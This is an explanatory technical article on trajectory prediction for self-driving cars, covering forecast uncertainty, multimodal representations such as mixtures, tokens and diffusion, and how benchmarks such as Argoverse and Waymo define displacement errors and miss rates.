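# Uncertainty and Miss Rates in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles

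## What does a trajectory forecaster do, and what is it uncertain about?

Trajectory prediction, often called motion forecasting, means estimating where the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around a self-driving car will be over the next few seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so its software has to plan around where other road users will be as well as where they are now. Researchers call the self-driving car the ego vehicle and the road users around it agents. The model that predicts the agents' motion is the forecaster.

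Trajectory forecasting is difficult largely because one past can lead to several futures. For example, an ego vehicle driving on the right-hand side of the road is heading straight towards a junction, and an oncoming car is approaching in a lane marked for going straight or turning left. If the oncoming car goes straight, the two cars pass each other, but if it turns left, it crosses the ego vehicle's path. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), uses a car in such a lane to illustrate these multiple futures.

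### From sensors to a planned path

Developers have commonly built driving software as a chain of separate modules since the DARPA Grand Challenge of 2004, a US government race for driverless vehicles (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, 2025). The first module, perception, uses camera images, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to detect the oncoming car and estimate its position, speed and heading. It links these estimates from frame to frame into a track. The forecaster takes the track and returns possible future trajectories. The planner then chooses the ego vehicle's path, discarding candidates that would probably end in a collision, and a controller converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts as the primary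 input to planning. If the forecaster gives the oncoming car's left turn too low a probability, the planner may keep the ego vehicle at the same speed through the junction.

Past tracks are the basic input. With five seconds of observation at ten samples per second, the forecaster receives fifty states for the oncoming car, each with a position, a velocity and an orientation. It also needs the tracks of other agents, since a pedestrian on the crossing can hold up a left turn. The second input is the high-definition map, a detailed survey of lanes, road edges, stop lines and crossings. Software typically extracts the 50 to 100 metres around the ego vehicle. The map shows that this lane permits a left turn. Traffic signals are a third input. In *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) attach a changing light state (red, yellow or green) to each lane segment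 in their formal problem statement. A red light for the oncoming lane would make a stop more likely than either of the two movements.

An automated vehicle cannot directly observe other road users' goals, so it has to infer them from motion, context and traffic rules (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*).

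For that reason, a forecaster usually outputs a set of K trajectories, each with a probability. A trajectory is a list of future positions, one for each time step up to the horizon (how far ahead the forecast reaches). For the oncoming car, a forecaster might return a straight trajectory with probability 0.7 and a left turn with probability 0.3. Each of these distinct futures is called a mode. Benchmarks cap K, often at six.

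### Measuring the error of a forecast

To score a forecast, an evaluator compares it with the ground truth, the trajectory that the agent takes in the recording. Suppose the oncoming car turned left, the horizon is three seconds, and the forecaster gives one position per second. Positions below are in metres, with the distance along the car's original direction first and the distance to its left second.

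| Time | Ground truth | Straight forecast | Error | Left-turn forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (7, 0) | (8, 0) | 1 m | (8, 0) | 1 m |
| 2 s | (12, 3) | (16, 0) | 5 m | (12, 5) | 2 m |
| 3 s | (12, 9) | (24, 0) | 15 m | (12, 12) | 3 m |

Write s(t) for the recorded position at step t, ŝ(t) for the forecast position, and T for the last step. The error at one step is the straight-line distance between the two, ‖ŝ(t) − s(t)‖. Four standard measures follow from it:

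- Average displacement error: ADE = (1/T) × the sum of ‖ŝ(t) − s(t)‖ over all steps from 1 to T
- Final displacement error, or endpoint error: FDE = ‖ŝ(T) − s(T)‖
- minADE = the smallest ADE among the K trajectories
- minFDE = the smallest FDE among the K trajectories

The straight forecast has an ADE of (1 + 5 + 15) / 3 = 7 metres and an FDE of 15 metres. The left-turn forecast has an ADE of (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 metres and an FDE of 3 metres. With K = 2, then, minADE is 2 metres and minFDE is 3 metres. The straight forecast drops out of the score, and so do the probabilities: the result would be the same had the forecaster given the turn a probability of 0.01. (The miss rate, which has its own section, replaces the distance with a yes-or-no threshold on endpoint error.)

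Definitions of minADE differ slightly, which can change a score. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses the smallest average error, as above. Shi and colleagues write that the best trajectory is the one with the smallest endpoint error, although their accompanying formula minimises the average error. A third forecast with errors of 0, 0 and 4 metres would have an ADE of 1.33 metres, which would become the minADE under the first rule. Under the second rule, minADE would stay at 2 metres because the left-turn forecast has a smaller endpoint error.

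Scoring a forecaster on the best of several guesses makes its error much lower. In the Argoverse 2 results for December 2022, the entry that won that year's challenge had an endpoint error of 4.61 metres with one trajectory and 1.36 metres with the best of six. A planner, however, does not know in advance which of the six to rely on.

### The recordings behind the scores

Forecasting suits machine learning because nobody has to label the correct answers by hand. For any moment in a recording, the next few seconds show what the agent did.

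Three public datasets recur in the literature. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios from six US cities, each with five seconds of observation and a six-second horizon. Each scenario has one focal agent, plus further scored agents within 30 metres of the ego vehicle. The agents include vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger and colleagues introduced, has an eight-second horizon and up to eight scored agents per scene, drawn from vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's *motion prediction* challenge page sets the scoring times at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. nuScenes is older and smaller, and *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, with labels for 23 classes of object. Its forecasting task scores only vehicles. It also has a six-second horizon, but with two samples per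 second, so a forecast has 12 points, compared with 60 in Argoverse 2.

The Argoverse 2 and Waymo teams searched their fleets' logs for difficult moments because ordinary driving is mostly straight and at a steady speed. An average error on either dataset therefore measures performance on a difficult minority of driving. Readers also cannot compare averages across datasets with different prediction horizons, agents and selection rules.

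### Two kinds of uncertainty, and sensor noise

The ground truth in the table is a left turn, but a moment earlier the driver might have turned or gone straight on. Suppose the driver has decided to turn but has neither signalled nor slowed. Nothing in the track, the map or the lights distinguishes this car from one that will go straight on. With a million more recordings of the same junction, the forecaster could accurately estimate the share of drivers who turn, but it still couldn't tell whether this driver will. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that remains however much data the model is trained on.

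Suppose the vehicle were instead a long articulated lorry, and the training data contained none. A lorry driver may swing out to the right to make room for a tight left turn. A forecaster trained only on cars could extend the swing and place the lorry on the wrong side of the junction. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, and recordings of lorries would reduce it. Such gaps are an ordinary problem. Wilson and colleagues, for example, warn against training on wintertime Detroit and then driving in Miami, where motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common.

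The probabilities alone do not separate the two. An output of 0.5 for each movement could mean that half of all drivers turn here, or that the model has seen nothing like this vehicle and its numbers mean little. (One remedy compares the forecasts of several models, an ensemble.) On paper the two parts add up. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses the law of total covariance, under which

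total covariance = aleatoric covariance + epistemic covariance,

where a covariance measures how widely the possible positions spread. The aleatoric term is the spread that each plausible model predicts, averaged over the models. The epistemic term is the spread between the models' central forecasts. Along a single direction the squares add, so standard deviations of 3 metres and 4 metres give a total of 5.

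Which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what the forecaster receives. Shi and colleagues list the state of nearby vehicles' lights among possible extra inputs. If the driver has signalled and perception passes the indicator state to the forecaster, much of the "irreducible" uncertainty about the turn disappears. More recordings without the indicator state would not have removed it. "Irreducible" therefore seems best read as "irreducible given these inputs".

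Sensor noise is another source of uncertainty, and papers classify it differently. If perception gets the oncoming car's heading wrong by three degrees, the forecast endpoint shifts sideways by about 1.3 metres over 24 metres of travel, and the error can resemble the start of a turn. *Diffusion^2* (2025) classifies sensor noise and measurement error as aleatoric uncertainty, along with human behaviour, because more training data cannot remove them. Abdel Madjid and colleagues also call sensor noise aleatoric, but they classify uncertainty by origin as well. In that second scheme, errors passed on from detection and tracking count as internal to the prediction system, as do its failures to generalise. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) distinguishes noise that puts things in the wrong position from noise that leads to a wrong understanding of the scene.

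The noise itself is aleatoric, since more recordings won't make a lidar more precise. The resulting forecast error is less clearly aleatoric, because most forecasters train on clean tracks, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues note, and training on noisy ones might reduce some of that error. The Waymo tracks are especially clean. Ettinger and colleagues produced them with offline software that can use the whole recording, including later frames that a car on the road would not yet have, so that forecasting research could concentrate on behaviour. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) tests forecasters by adding errors to agents' positions, speeds and headings in Argoverse 2, with a size that depends on the agent's distance from the ego vehicle. DeMo++, a top-ten forecaster on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, performed worse with these errors, and the study runs four other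 models to see whether the weakness is general.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

All the scores above come from open-loop tests, in which an evaluator compares the forecasts with a recording and the forecasts don't affect the scene. In a closed-loop test, the forecasts help steer a simulated or real car, the software receives new observations at every step, and the evaluator scores the drive.

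An open-loop score leaves out the forecast's effect on the scene. Suppose the forecaster at the junction raises the probability that the oncoming car will turn left, and the planner slows down. The oncoming driver, who would have waited, now sees a gap and turns. The forecast has helped cause the turn it predicted, and the scene no longer matches the recording. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which the forecast influences the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle influences the agents near it, and their behavior changes what the ego vehicle perceives next.

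The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that closed-loop tests also have drawbacks, because simulators differ from real streets and take a lot of computing to run. Some benchmarks compromise by using non-reactive simulation, in which the evaluator plays out the ego vehicle's plan against real logs while the other agents keep to their recorded motion and don't react to the ego vehicle.

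### When the software outputs only its own path

Developers can now replace the chain of modules with an end-to-end model, which they train as a whole for the final driving task. The model takes in sensor data and outputs the ego vehicle's path. Guan and colleagues describe many of these models up to 2026, including some that write the plan as text.

Driving models differ in whether they produce an explicit forecast for the oncoming car. Wang and colleagues distinguish "monolithic" end-to-end models, which produce no explicit forecasts of other agents, from "modular" ones, which keep perception, forecasting and planning as recognisable parts but train them together. With a monolithic model, an evaluator therefore has no trajectory for the oncoming car from which to compute a minFDE or a miss rate. Guan and colleagues divide the models that learn to forecast into two groups. In some, forecasting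 is used only during training, to improve the model's internal representation, and developers remove it before deployment. Others still produce forecasts while the car drives, so engineers can inspect them and safety checks can use them.

End-to-end driving models still face uncertainty about other drivers. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that one such model's planned speeds seemed to vary most where other agents moved unpredictably or traffic signals were involved, and interprets the variation as at least partly aleatoric. However, the spread in the ego vehicle's planned speed does not show which agent caused it.

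Researchers often score the planned ego path with the same displacement formulas they use for forecasts, but the error means something different. A forecast's error measures how far it was from what the oncoming car did. A plan's error measures its distance from the recorded ego path, which, as Guan and colleagues stress, is one human driver's choice in one set of circumstances. At an unprotected turn, a driver may reasonably wait, creep forward or go. A plan that stops five metres short of where the human driver stopped may therefore be safe, while a forecast that puts the oncoming car five metres short of its true position may lead the planner to treat an occupied lane as clear.

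## How do forecasters represent several possible futures?

A forecaster that outputs a single trajectory does badly wherever drivers have a real choice. For example, at a T-junction with a wall opposite, half of the arriving cars might turn left and half right. Four seconds later, the left-turning cars are at (8, 20) and the right-turning cars at (8, −20), where the coordinates are metres ahead and metres to the left. Always predicting a left turn gives a squared endpoint error of 0 for half the cars and 40² = 1,600 for the rest, an average of 800. Predicting the midpoint, (8, 0), gives an error of 20² = 400 for every car. A forecaster trained to minimise this error therefore learns to predict the midpoint, so its forecast shows the car driving straight towards the wall and stopping across the road it was joining. If the forecaster averaged speed and steering instead of positions, the left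 and right steering would cancel but the speed would remain, so the predicted path would run into the wall.

Minimising the distance error instead of its square can keep a model from averaging the possible futures, but the model still predicts only one. If 60% of cars turn left and the rest end up 40 metres away from them, always predicting the left turn gives an average error of 0.4 × 40 = 16 metres, compared with 20 metres for the midpoint. The model therefore learns to predict the left turn, and the planner gets no warning about the other 40% of drivers.

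According to the survey *Uncertainty Modeling in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2025), single-trajectory forecasters in early driving software sometimes predicted a diagonal path between "straight on" and "right", cutting across lanes or medians. The planner could only check whether its own path hit that one trajectory. With several weighted trajectories, it can estimate the probability of a collision.

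### Uncertainty about intention and about execution

The survey separates uncertainty about intent (which way the driver will go) from uncertainty about control (exactly how the driver will carry it out), because two drivers who both turn left won't end up in exactly the same place. Most forecasters represent intent with a probability for each mode, and control with a spread around each mode's trajectory.

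The spread grows with the horizon because small differences in speed and acceleration add up. If a forecaster's estimates of a car's speed and constant acceleration have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.5 m/s and 0.3 m/s², the position along the road after t seconds has a standard deviation of √((0.5t)² + (0.15t²)²). That is about 0.5 metres after one second, 2 metres after three and 10 metres after eight. Real drivers correct their speed, so the last figure is probably too high. The sideways spread usually stays smaller because lanes confine it. Uncertainty about intention can shrink as the agent moves. Once the car at the T-junction starts to turn, one mode loses nearly all of its probability.

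### Weighted trajectories and mixture models

The simplest representation is a list of K weighted trajectories. MultiPath, a Waymo forecaster from 2019, started from a fixed set of typical trajectories, called anchors. For each agent, it output a probability for every anchor and a correction to that anchor's path. A small set of anchors that suits every scene is hard to find. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mode-as-Sequence* that developers tend to use many anchors instead and then have to discard most of the resulting trajectories.

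Adding a spread to each trajectory gives a mixture model. With s(t) again as the recorded position, write ŝₖ(t) for the forecast position in mode k, πₖ for the mode's probability and Σₖ(t) for its covariance. A mixture of Gaussians gives the recorded trajectory the density

p(s) = Σₖ πₖ × Πₜ N(s(t); ŝₖ(t), Σₖ(t)),

where N is the bell-shaped normal density, the sum runs over the K modes and the product over the time steps. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(s), which is small when the forecaster gave a high density to what the agent did.

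For an error s − ŝ along one direction, a single Gaussian with standard deviation σ contributes (s − ŝ)²/(2σ²) + log σ to the loss, plus a constant. A larger σ shrinks the first term but raises the second. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error, so the forecaster can learn a spread from recordings that contain only positions. Some models, including Zhou and colleagues', instead use a Laplace distribution with density (1/(2b)) × exp(−|s − ŝ|/b), which contributes |s − ŝ|/b + log(2b) to the loss. When σ = b = 1 metre, an error of 10 metres adds 50 to the Gaussian loss and 10 to the Laplace loss, so a few extreme recordings have less influence on a Laplace model.

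The product over time steps treats errors at different steps as independent once the mode is known, but they are correlated. A driver who is slower than forecast after two seconds is usually still behind after four, and the formula multiplies in a separate penalty at each step for the same slow driving. Drawing each position separately from the mixture would also produce a jagged path, so the spreads describe where the agent may be at each moment better than they describe whole trajectories.

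Training directly on the mixture loss can also cause mode collapse, in which all the components predict nearly identical trajectories. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradient descent often leads to this, and gives an example in which a mixture collapsed when fitted by gradient descent to points from three separate Gaussian clusters in a plane.

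### Winner-takes-all training

The common remedy is winner-takes-all training, in which each recording corrects only one of the K trajectories. For every recording, the training program goes through these steps:

1. The forecaster outputs K trajectories and their probabilities.
2. The program measures the distance from each trajectory to the recorded one.
3. It selects the closest trajectory, k*, as the winner.
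4. It moves the winner towards the recording and leaves the other trajectories alone.
5. It raises the winner's probability, which lowers the others because they sum to one.

For a Gaussian mixture the loss becomes −log πₖ* − Σₜ log N(s(t); ŝₖ*(t), Σₖ*(t)), without the sum over modes.

At the T-junction with K = 2, one trajectory may at first lean slightly left and the other slightly right. Left-turn recordings then correct only the left-leaning trajectory, and right-turn recordings don't pull it back towards the wall. Wu and colleagues show that this is nearly the same procedure as K-means, a standard method for dividing points into K clusters. The best position for each trajectory is the mean of the recordings closest to it. Because averaging still happens within each cluster, a trajectory could still end up between two exits if the junction had three exits and K were 2.

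The method can also make the probabilities misleading. Suppose 60% of drivers go straight and 40% turn left, and the trained model predicts six trajectories that go straight at different speeds, each with a probability of 0.1, and two that turn left, each with a probability of 0.2. A program that keeps only the two most probable trajectories will keep both left turns and drop every trajectory that goes straight, even though more drivers go straight.

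Wu and colleagues found large errors of this kind in Wayformer, a 2022 forecaster that they set to produce 64 candidates. On nuScenes, the five most probable candidates had a minFDE of 8.29 metres. A version trained to output only five trajectories had 2.98 metres. To repair the probabilities, they left the 64 trajectories unchanged and retrained the probability output with shared credit. Each trajectory received the share

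wₖ = πₖ p(s | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(s | j),

where p(s | k) is the density of the recording under mode k, so that near neighbours of the winner also gained. The minFDE of the top five fell to 5.70 metres. On the Waymo data the same repair helped less, lowering it from 10.99 to 10.37 metres, and the miss rate (the share of cases in which no submitted trajectory ends close enough) rose from 69.5% to 75.7%. All these errors are far above those of leading benchmark entries, so they are useful for comparing methods within the study and little else. (Calibration has its own section.)

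When training corrects only the predicted trajectory closest to the real one, a trajectory that starts in a bad place may never be corrected and so stay useless. *Hierarchical Light Transformer Ensembles for Multimodal Trajectory Forecasting* (2024) describes two earlier remedies. One gives every trajectory at least a small correction, but this slowly pulls the trajectories that aren't closest toward a middle position, which partly brings back the averaging problem. The other corrects the n closest trajectories and reduces n as training goes on. *Multimodal Motion Prediction with Stacked Transformers* (2021) instead divides the space of endpoints into regions and corrects all the trajectories assigned to the region where the agent ended up.

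Trajectories can also duplicate each other. Zhou and colleagues' model, ModeSeq, produces its trajectories one at a time, each depending on those before it. In training, the winner is the earliest trajectory that comes within a set distance of the recording, even if a later one is closer. Later near-copies count as wrong, which pushes the model to predict other futures instead. On the Waymo validation data, replacing winner-takes-all with this rule lowered ModeSeq's miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6% but raised minFDE, the endpoint error of the best trajectory, from 1.15 to 1.19 metres.

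### Heatmaps and occupancy grids

A heatmap forecaster divides the area around the agent into small squares and outputs the probability that the agent will be in each one at the end of the horizon, so it doesn't have to choose K trajectories during training. Developers typically train it against a target map with a small peak at the recorded endpoint. At the T-junction, the heatmap has one bright patch down each arm of the road and almost nothing at the wall. HOME, a heatmap forecaster from 2021, worked this way and then produced a trajectory for each selected endpoint.

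The amount of computation grows with the number of squares. An area of 200 by 200 metres divided into half-metre squares has 160,000 of them for each agent, and using larger squares makes the prediction less precise. GOHOME, the successor to HOME, reduced the computation by ranking the lanes and calculating probabilities only along the most likely ones. This approach relies on agents keeping to the mapped lanes, so it is poorly suited to pedestrians crossing between parked cars.

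An occupancy grid looks similar but gives the probability that *any* road user will be in a given square at a given moment. These probabilities don't have to sum to one, since several squares can be occupied at once. Wang and colleagues class such grids as descriptions of a scene rather than of an object. A planner that only needs to avoid occupied space can use the grid directly. But the grid does not record whether the cyclist in one square after three seconds is the same cyclist in another square after four, so an evaluator cannot compute a minFDE or a miss rate from it without first reconstructing trajectories.

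### Trajectories as sequences of tokens

A language model writes a sentence by choosing one word-like unit, or token, after another. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to traffic, with each token representing half a second of movement. It first divides the possible displacement along each axis, from −18 to +18 metres, into 128 steps. Because speeds rarely change abruptly, it then codes each movement as a change from the previous one, which requires only 13 options per axis, or 13² = 169 tokens. Sixteen tokens make an eight-second trajectory.

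The probability of a whole scene is a product over time steps and agents. If aₜⁿ is the token of agent n at step t, and S is the map, the traffic lights and the past tracks, then

p(all tokens | S) = Πₜ Πₙ p(aₜⁿ | all agents' earlier tokens, S).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product on recorded tokens. The model needs no anchors, and training doesn't select a winner. At the T-junction, the model can give half the probability to a token that bends left and half to one that bends right. It then samples one of them at random, and every later token depends on that choice, so a trajectory that starts turning left normally continues left.

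The model predicts each agent's token independently within a half-second step, then uses all of the tokens to predict the next step. Seff and colleagues justify this delay by noting that drivers generally need at least 500 milliseconds to release the accelerator when a car ahead brakes. Letting the agents' forecasts respond to each other makes the scenes more plausible. With this interaction, the rate at which two forecast agents collided was 2.9%, compared with 4.0% when the model forecast each agent alone. Combining separate forecasts also takes a lot of computation, since six trajectories for each of eight agents give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible scenes.

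Each sampled future, or rollout, covers one possibility, so the model has to sample many and group them. The next table combines two experiments by Seff and colleagues, both of which used a single copy of the model and two interacting agents. Here a miss means that none of the six final scenes was right for both agents.

| Rollouts | Joint miss rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6% | 19.9 ms |
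| 32 | 52.7% | 27.5 ms |
| 64 | 51.1% | 43.8 ms |
| 128 | 50.2% | 75.8 ms |
| 256 | 49.7% | 137.7 ms |

Increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 64 lowers the miss rate by 4.5 percentage points and takes 24 milliseconds longer. Going from 64 to 256 lowers it by another 1.4 points and takes almost 94 milliseconds longer. Adding separately trained copies of the model helps more than adding rollouts. Eight copies with 64 rollouts each had a joint miss rate of 41.0%, compared with 49.4% for one copy with the same total of 512 rollouts.

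Token models can build up errors on the road because each step starts from the model's own earlier tokens, whereas in training it starts from the recorded past. Seff and colleagues draw only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability at each step. They found that this improved the samples, but it can prevent a rare swerve from appearing in any rollout.

Waymo has since scaled up this design. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained such models on about 447,000 hours of driving to forecast the motion of eight agents over 11 seconds. They report that drawing and grouping more samples from a small model made it competitive with larger ones up to a point, beyond which a larger model with fewer samples needed less computation for the same result.

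### Diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion models also produce futures by random draws, but they draw a whole trajectory at once. In training, the program adds random noise to a recorded trajectory and the model learns to remove it. To forecast, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up over several passes, with the map and the past tracks as guidance. Different starting noise can lead to different turns. MotionDiffuser, a 2023 forecaster, worked in this way. (An older method, in Trajectron++ from 2020, draws a hidden category first and then generates acceleration and steering to match it.)

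Speed is the main drawback. If a model needs ten passes per trajectory and 64 trajectories to cover the possibilities, it must compute 640 passes, although a graphics processor can run many of them in parallel. Independent draws can also repeat a common future many times before a rare one appears.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TrajFlow*, address both problems with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Let Y⁰ be random noise and Y¹ the recorded trajectory. The program mixes them as

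Yᵗ = (1 − t)Y⁰ + tY¹,

where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all trajectory) and has nothing to do with driving time. In the standard method, a network learns the direction Y¹ − Y⁰ by minimising squared error, and then follows that direction in small steps.

Taking only one step brings back the problem of averaging. At t = 0 the input is pure noise and carries no information about which way the driver turned. The direction with the smallest squared error is therefore the average of all recorded trajectories minus the noise, and a single step in that direction lands on the average. TrajFlow avoids this by outputting 64 trajectories together and correcting only the closest one, as in winner-takes-all training. In Yan and colleagues' tests on the Waymo validation data, minFDE was 1.386 metres with one step and 1.385 metres with ten. The repeated denoising that defines diffusion seems to have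 contributed almost nothing, and in practice TrajFlow works much like a mixture forecaster with noise among its inputs.

### From many candidates to K trajectories

A benchmark accepts only a few trajectories, however the forecaster represents possible futures, and planners can handle only a limited number too. An ensemble of eight MotionLM copies generated 512 rollouts per copy, or 4,096 in all, for a submission of six trajectories. Wu and colleagues warn that a large number of improbable futures can make a car brake abruptly in ordinary traffic.

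One common method is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most probable candidate, deletes every other candidate that ends within a set distance of it (1.2 metres in most of Wu and colleagues' tests), and repeats until it has kept K. Another method clusters candidates by endpoint and replaces each cluster with its probability-weighted average. MotionLM starts with suppression and then applies clustering, using the share of rollouts in each cluster as that cluster's probability.

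The best choice depends on the score. Suppose a braking car will stop at 0 metres with probability 0.40, at 10 metres with probability 0.35 or at 14 metres with probability 0.25, and that a forecast more than 1 metre out is a miss. With K = 1, three rules for choosing the endpoint disagree:

| Aim | Chosen endpoint | Misses | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest misses | 0 m | 60% | 7.0 m |
| Smallest mean error | 10 m | 65% | 5.0 m |
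| Smallest mean squared error | 7 m | 100% | 5.6 m |

To avoid misses, a forecaster should choose the endpoint with the most probability nearby, however far away the rest lies. Mean error depends on the distance to every possible outcome, so an endpoint between two clusters can be a good choice for reducing it, even if no car ever stops there. Increasing K, the number of predicted trajectories, reduces the conflict between these goals but doesn't remove it.

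HOME offers two ways of picking endpoints from its heatmap, one for fewer misses and one for a smaller final error, and users can switch between them without retraining the model. *The WayHome* (2023) describes a procedure for picking endpoints that lower Waymo's miss rate. It first adds up the heatmap's probability around each point, over an area about as large as the permitted error. It then takes the point with the highest total as an endpoint, blanks out the surrounding area so that no second endpoint can cover it, and repeats. The match to Waymo's permitted area is imperfect because that area rotates with the agent's heading, so the procedure uses endpoints less efficiently on turns.

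The conflict persists in newer models. Wu and colleagues reduced 64 candidates to five on the Waymo data with three forecasters:

| Forecaster | minFDE, suppression | minFDE, merging | Miss rate, suppression | Miss rate, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR-e2e | 5.86 m | 3.55 m | 59.1% | 60.2% |
| EMP | 6.66 m | 3.86 m | 63.1% | 65.8% |
| Wayformer | 10.78 m | 4.97 m | 68.4% | 75.7% |

Merging cut Wayformer's minFDE by more than half but produced more misses, probably because merged trajectories often end between the places where cars go, close enough to lower the average error but too far away to count as hits. The pattern was weaker on nuScenes, where merging raised the miss rate for only one of the three. On the Waymo data, training a model to output exactly five trajectories gave a lower minFDE and miss rate than either method, so selection is useful mainly when the number of trajectories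 has to stay adjustable.

### How the families compare

Recent models combine these methods. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) forecasts step by step like a token model, but each step is a list of 24 continuous numbers that describes 1.5 seconds of motion. Four steps cover the six-second horizon of Argoverse 2. The model runs six such sequences in parallel, trains them with winner-takes-all, and makes no random draws.

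The next table shows results for single models on the Argoverse 2 test set with K = 6. QCNet (2023) outputs six whole trajectories and then refines them, while DONUT (2025) builds each trajectory from refined segments. Xu and colleagues measured the times on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, with one scenario at a time. The ModeSeq scores come from Zhou and colleagues.

| Model | minFDE | Miss rate | Time per scenario |
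|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 1.29 m | 16% | 35.6 ms |
| ModeSeq | 1.26 m | 14% | not measured on this card |
| DONUT | 1.16 m | 14% | 126.7 ms |
| MoCAR | 1.17 m | 13% | 66.8 ms |

Predicting the future in segments appears to help, but it takes longer to compute. A car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre while QCNet computes and 1.8 metres while DONUT does. Times from different studies aren't comparable, however. Zhou and colleagues measured 69 milliseconds for QCNet on Waymo scenes, enough time for the same car to travel about one metre. In the same test, ModeSeq took 143 milliseconds with six trajectories. The researchers report about 48 milliseconds for a version that computes all its trajectories in parallel.

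On the Waymo test set, the gap between families is even smaller. Yan and colleagues report a minFDE of 1.1667 metres for TrajFlow and 1.1668 for BeTop, a 2024 model without flow matching. Their miss rates are 11.6% and 11.8%. ModeSeq, which like them is a single model that doesn't use lidar data, has a lower minFDE of 1.08 metres but a higher miss rate of 12.4%. MotionLM's minFDE of 1.12 metres and miss rate of 10.6% came from an ensemble, so they don't show that tokens are the better representation.

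These scores count only the closest of the six trajectories, so they don't measure the main differences between the families: the shape of the spread, the probabilities and the ability to sample a thousand more futures. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested MoCAR's probabilities only for ranking, and that nobody has yet tested whether the probabilities suit a planner.

Zhou and colleagues write that many industrial systems pass no more than three trajectories per agent to the planner. On the Waymo validation data, QCNet had a miss rate of 12.5% when trained to output six trajectories and 20.1% when trained to output three. ModeSeq's miss rates were 12.1% and 19.7%.

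## How is a miss counted, and what does it show that an average hides?

The miss rates in the last section came from several benchmarks, which define a miss in different ways. In all of them, a miss is a case in which none of the K trajectories comes close enough to what the agent did, and the miss rate is the share of such cases. In its simplest form, for N scored cases and a limit of d metres,

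miss rate = (1/N) × the number of cases in which minₖ ‖ŝₖ(T) − s(T)‖ > d,

where minₖ picks the closest of the K endpoints. For minFDE, an evaluator averages that smallest distance over the N cases instead of comparing it with d.

### A fixed limit of two metres

Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019) took the miss rate in *Argoverse* from a paper on generating the movements of players in team sports. In their benchmark, now known as Argoverse 1, the forecaster observes two seconds of motion and predicts the next three. One sentence of the paper gives the limit for a miss as 1.0 metre, but the definition that follows and the results both use 2.0 metres.

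The paper does not explain why it uses 2 metres for forecasts. It uses the same distance to decide whether its tracking software has lost a vehicle, and notes there that 2 metres is half the length of an average American family car. Two metres is also about half the width of a lane, since lanes in the dataset average 3.84 metres wide in Miami and 3.97 metres in Pittsburgh. A forecast that puts a car in the middle of the neighbouring lane is therefore normally a miss. The rule is much stricter along the lane, because a car at 50 km/h covers 2 metres in about a seventh of a second.

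Argoverse 2 doubled the horizon to six seconds and kept the limit at 2.0 metres. An endpoint error of 2 metres corresponds to an error in average speed of 2.4 km/h over three seconds, but only 1.2 km/h over six. A forecaster can cover a wider range of speeds by making several guesses. Six endpoints placed 4 metres apart along one lane cover 24 metres of road, or a range of about 14 km/h in average speed. If the agent might also turn, and the forecaster gives three endpoints to each direction, the range for each falls to about 7 km/h.

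### Limits that grow with speed and time

Ettinger and colleagues argue that a single distance is not enough for eight-second forecasts of agents moving at very different speeds. They wanted stricter limits for slow agents and for the near future. They also wanted to separate errors across the direction of travel, which can mean the wrong lane, from errors along it, which can mean the wrong speed. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page for 2025 lists these limits:

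| Time of the forecast | Limit across | Limit along |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 m | 2 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| 8 s | 3 m | 6 m |

The evaluator multiplies both limits by a scale that depends on the agent's speed v at the start of the forecast. The scale is 0.5 below 1.4 m/s, which is roughly walking pace, and 1 above 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h. Between those speeds,

scale = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4).

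For a car that starts at 5 m/s (18 km/h), the scale is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.6 / 9.6 = 0.6875. Two forecasts for such a car get opposite results under the two kinds of rule:

| | Forecast at 8 s | Forecast at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Error along | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| Error across | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Straight-line error | 3.64 m | 1.92 m |
| Result with a 2 m limit | miss | hit |
| Waymo's limit along | 4.125 m | 1.375 m |
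| Waymo's limit across | 2.06 m | 0.69 m |
| Result with Waymo's limits | hit | miss |

If the car is still travelling at 5 m/s, the eight-second forecast puts it in the right lane but about 0.7 seconds early or late. The three-second forecast has a smaller error, but the error is 1.5 metres to one side, and a car that far over may be changing lanes or pulling out around a parked van.

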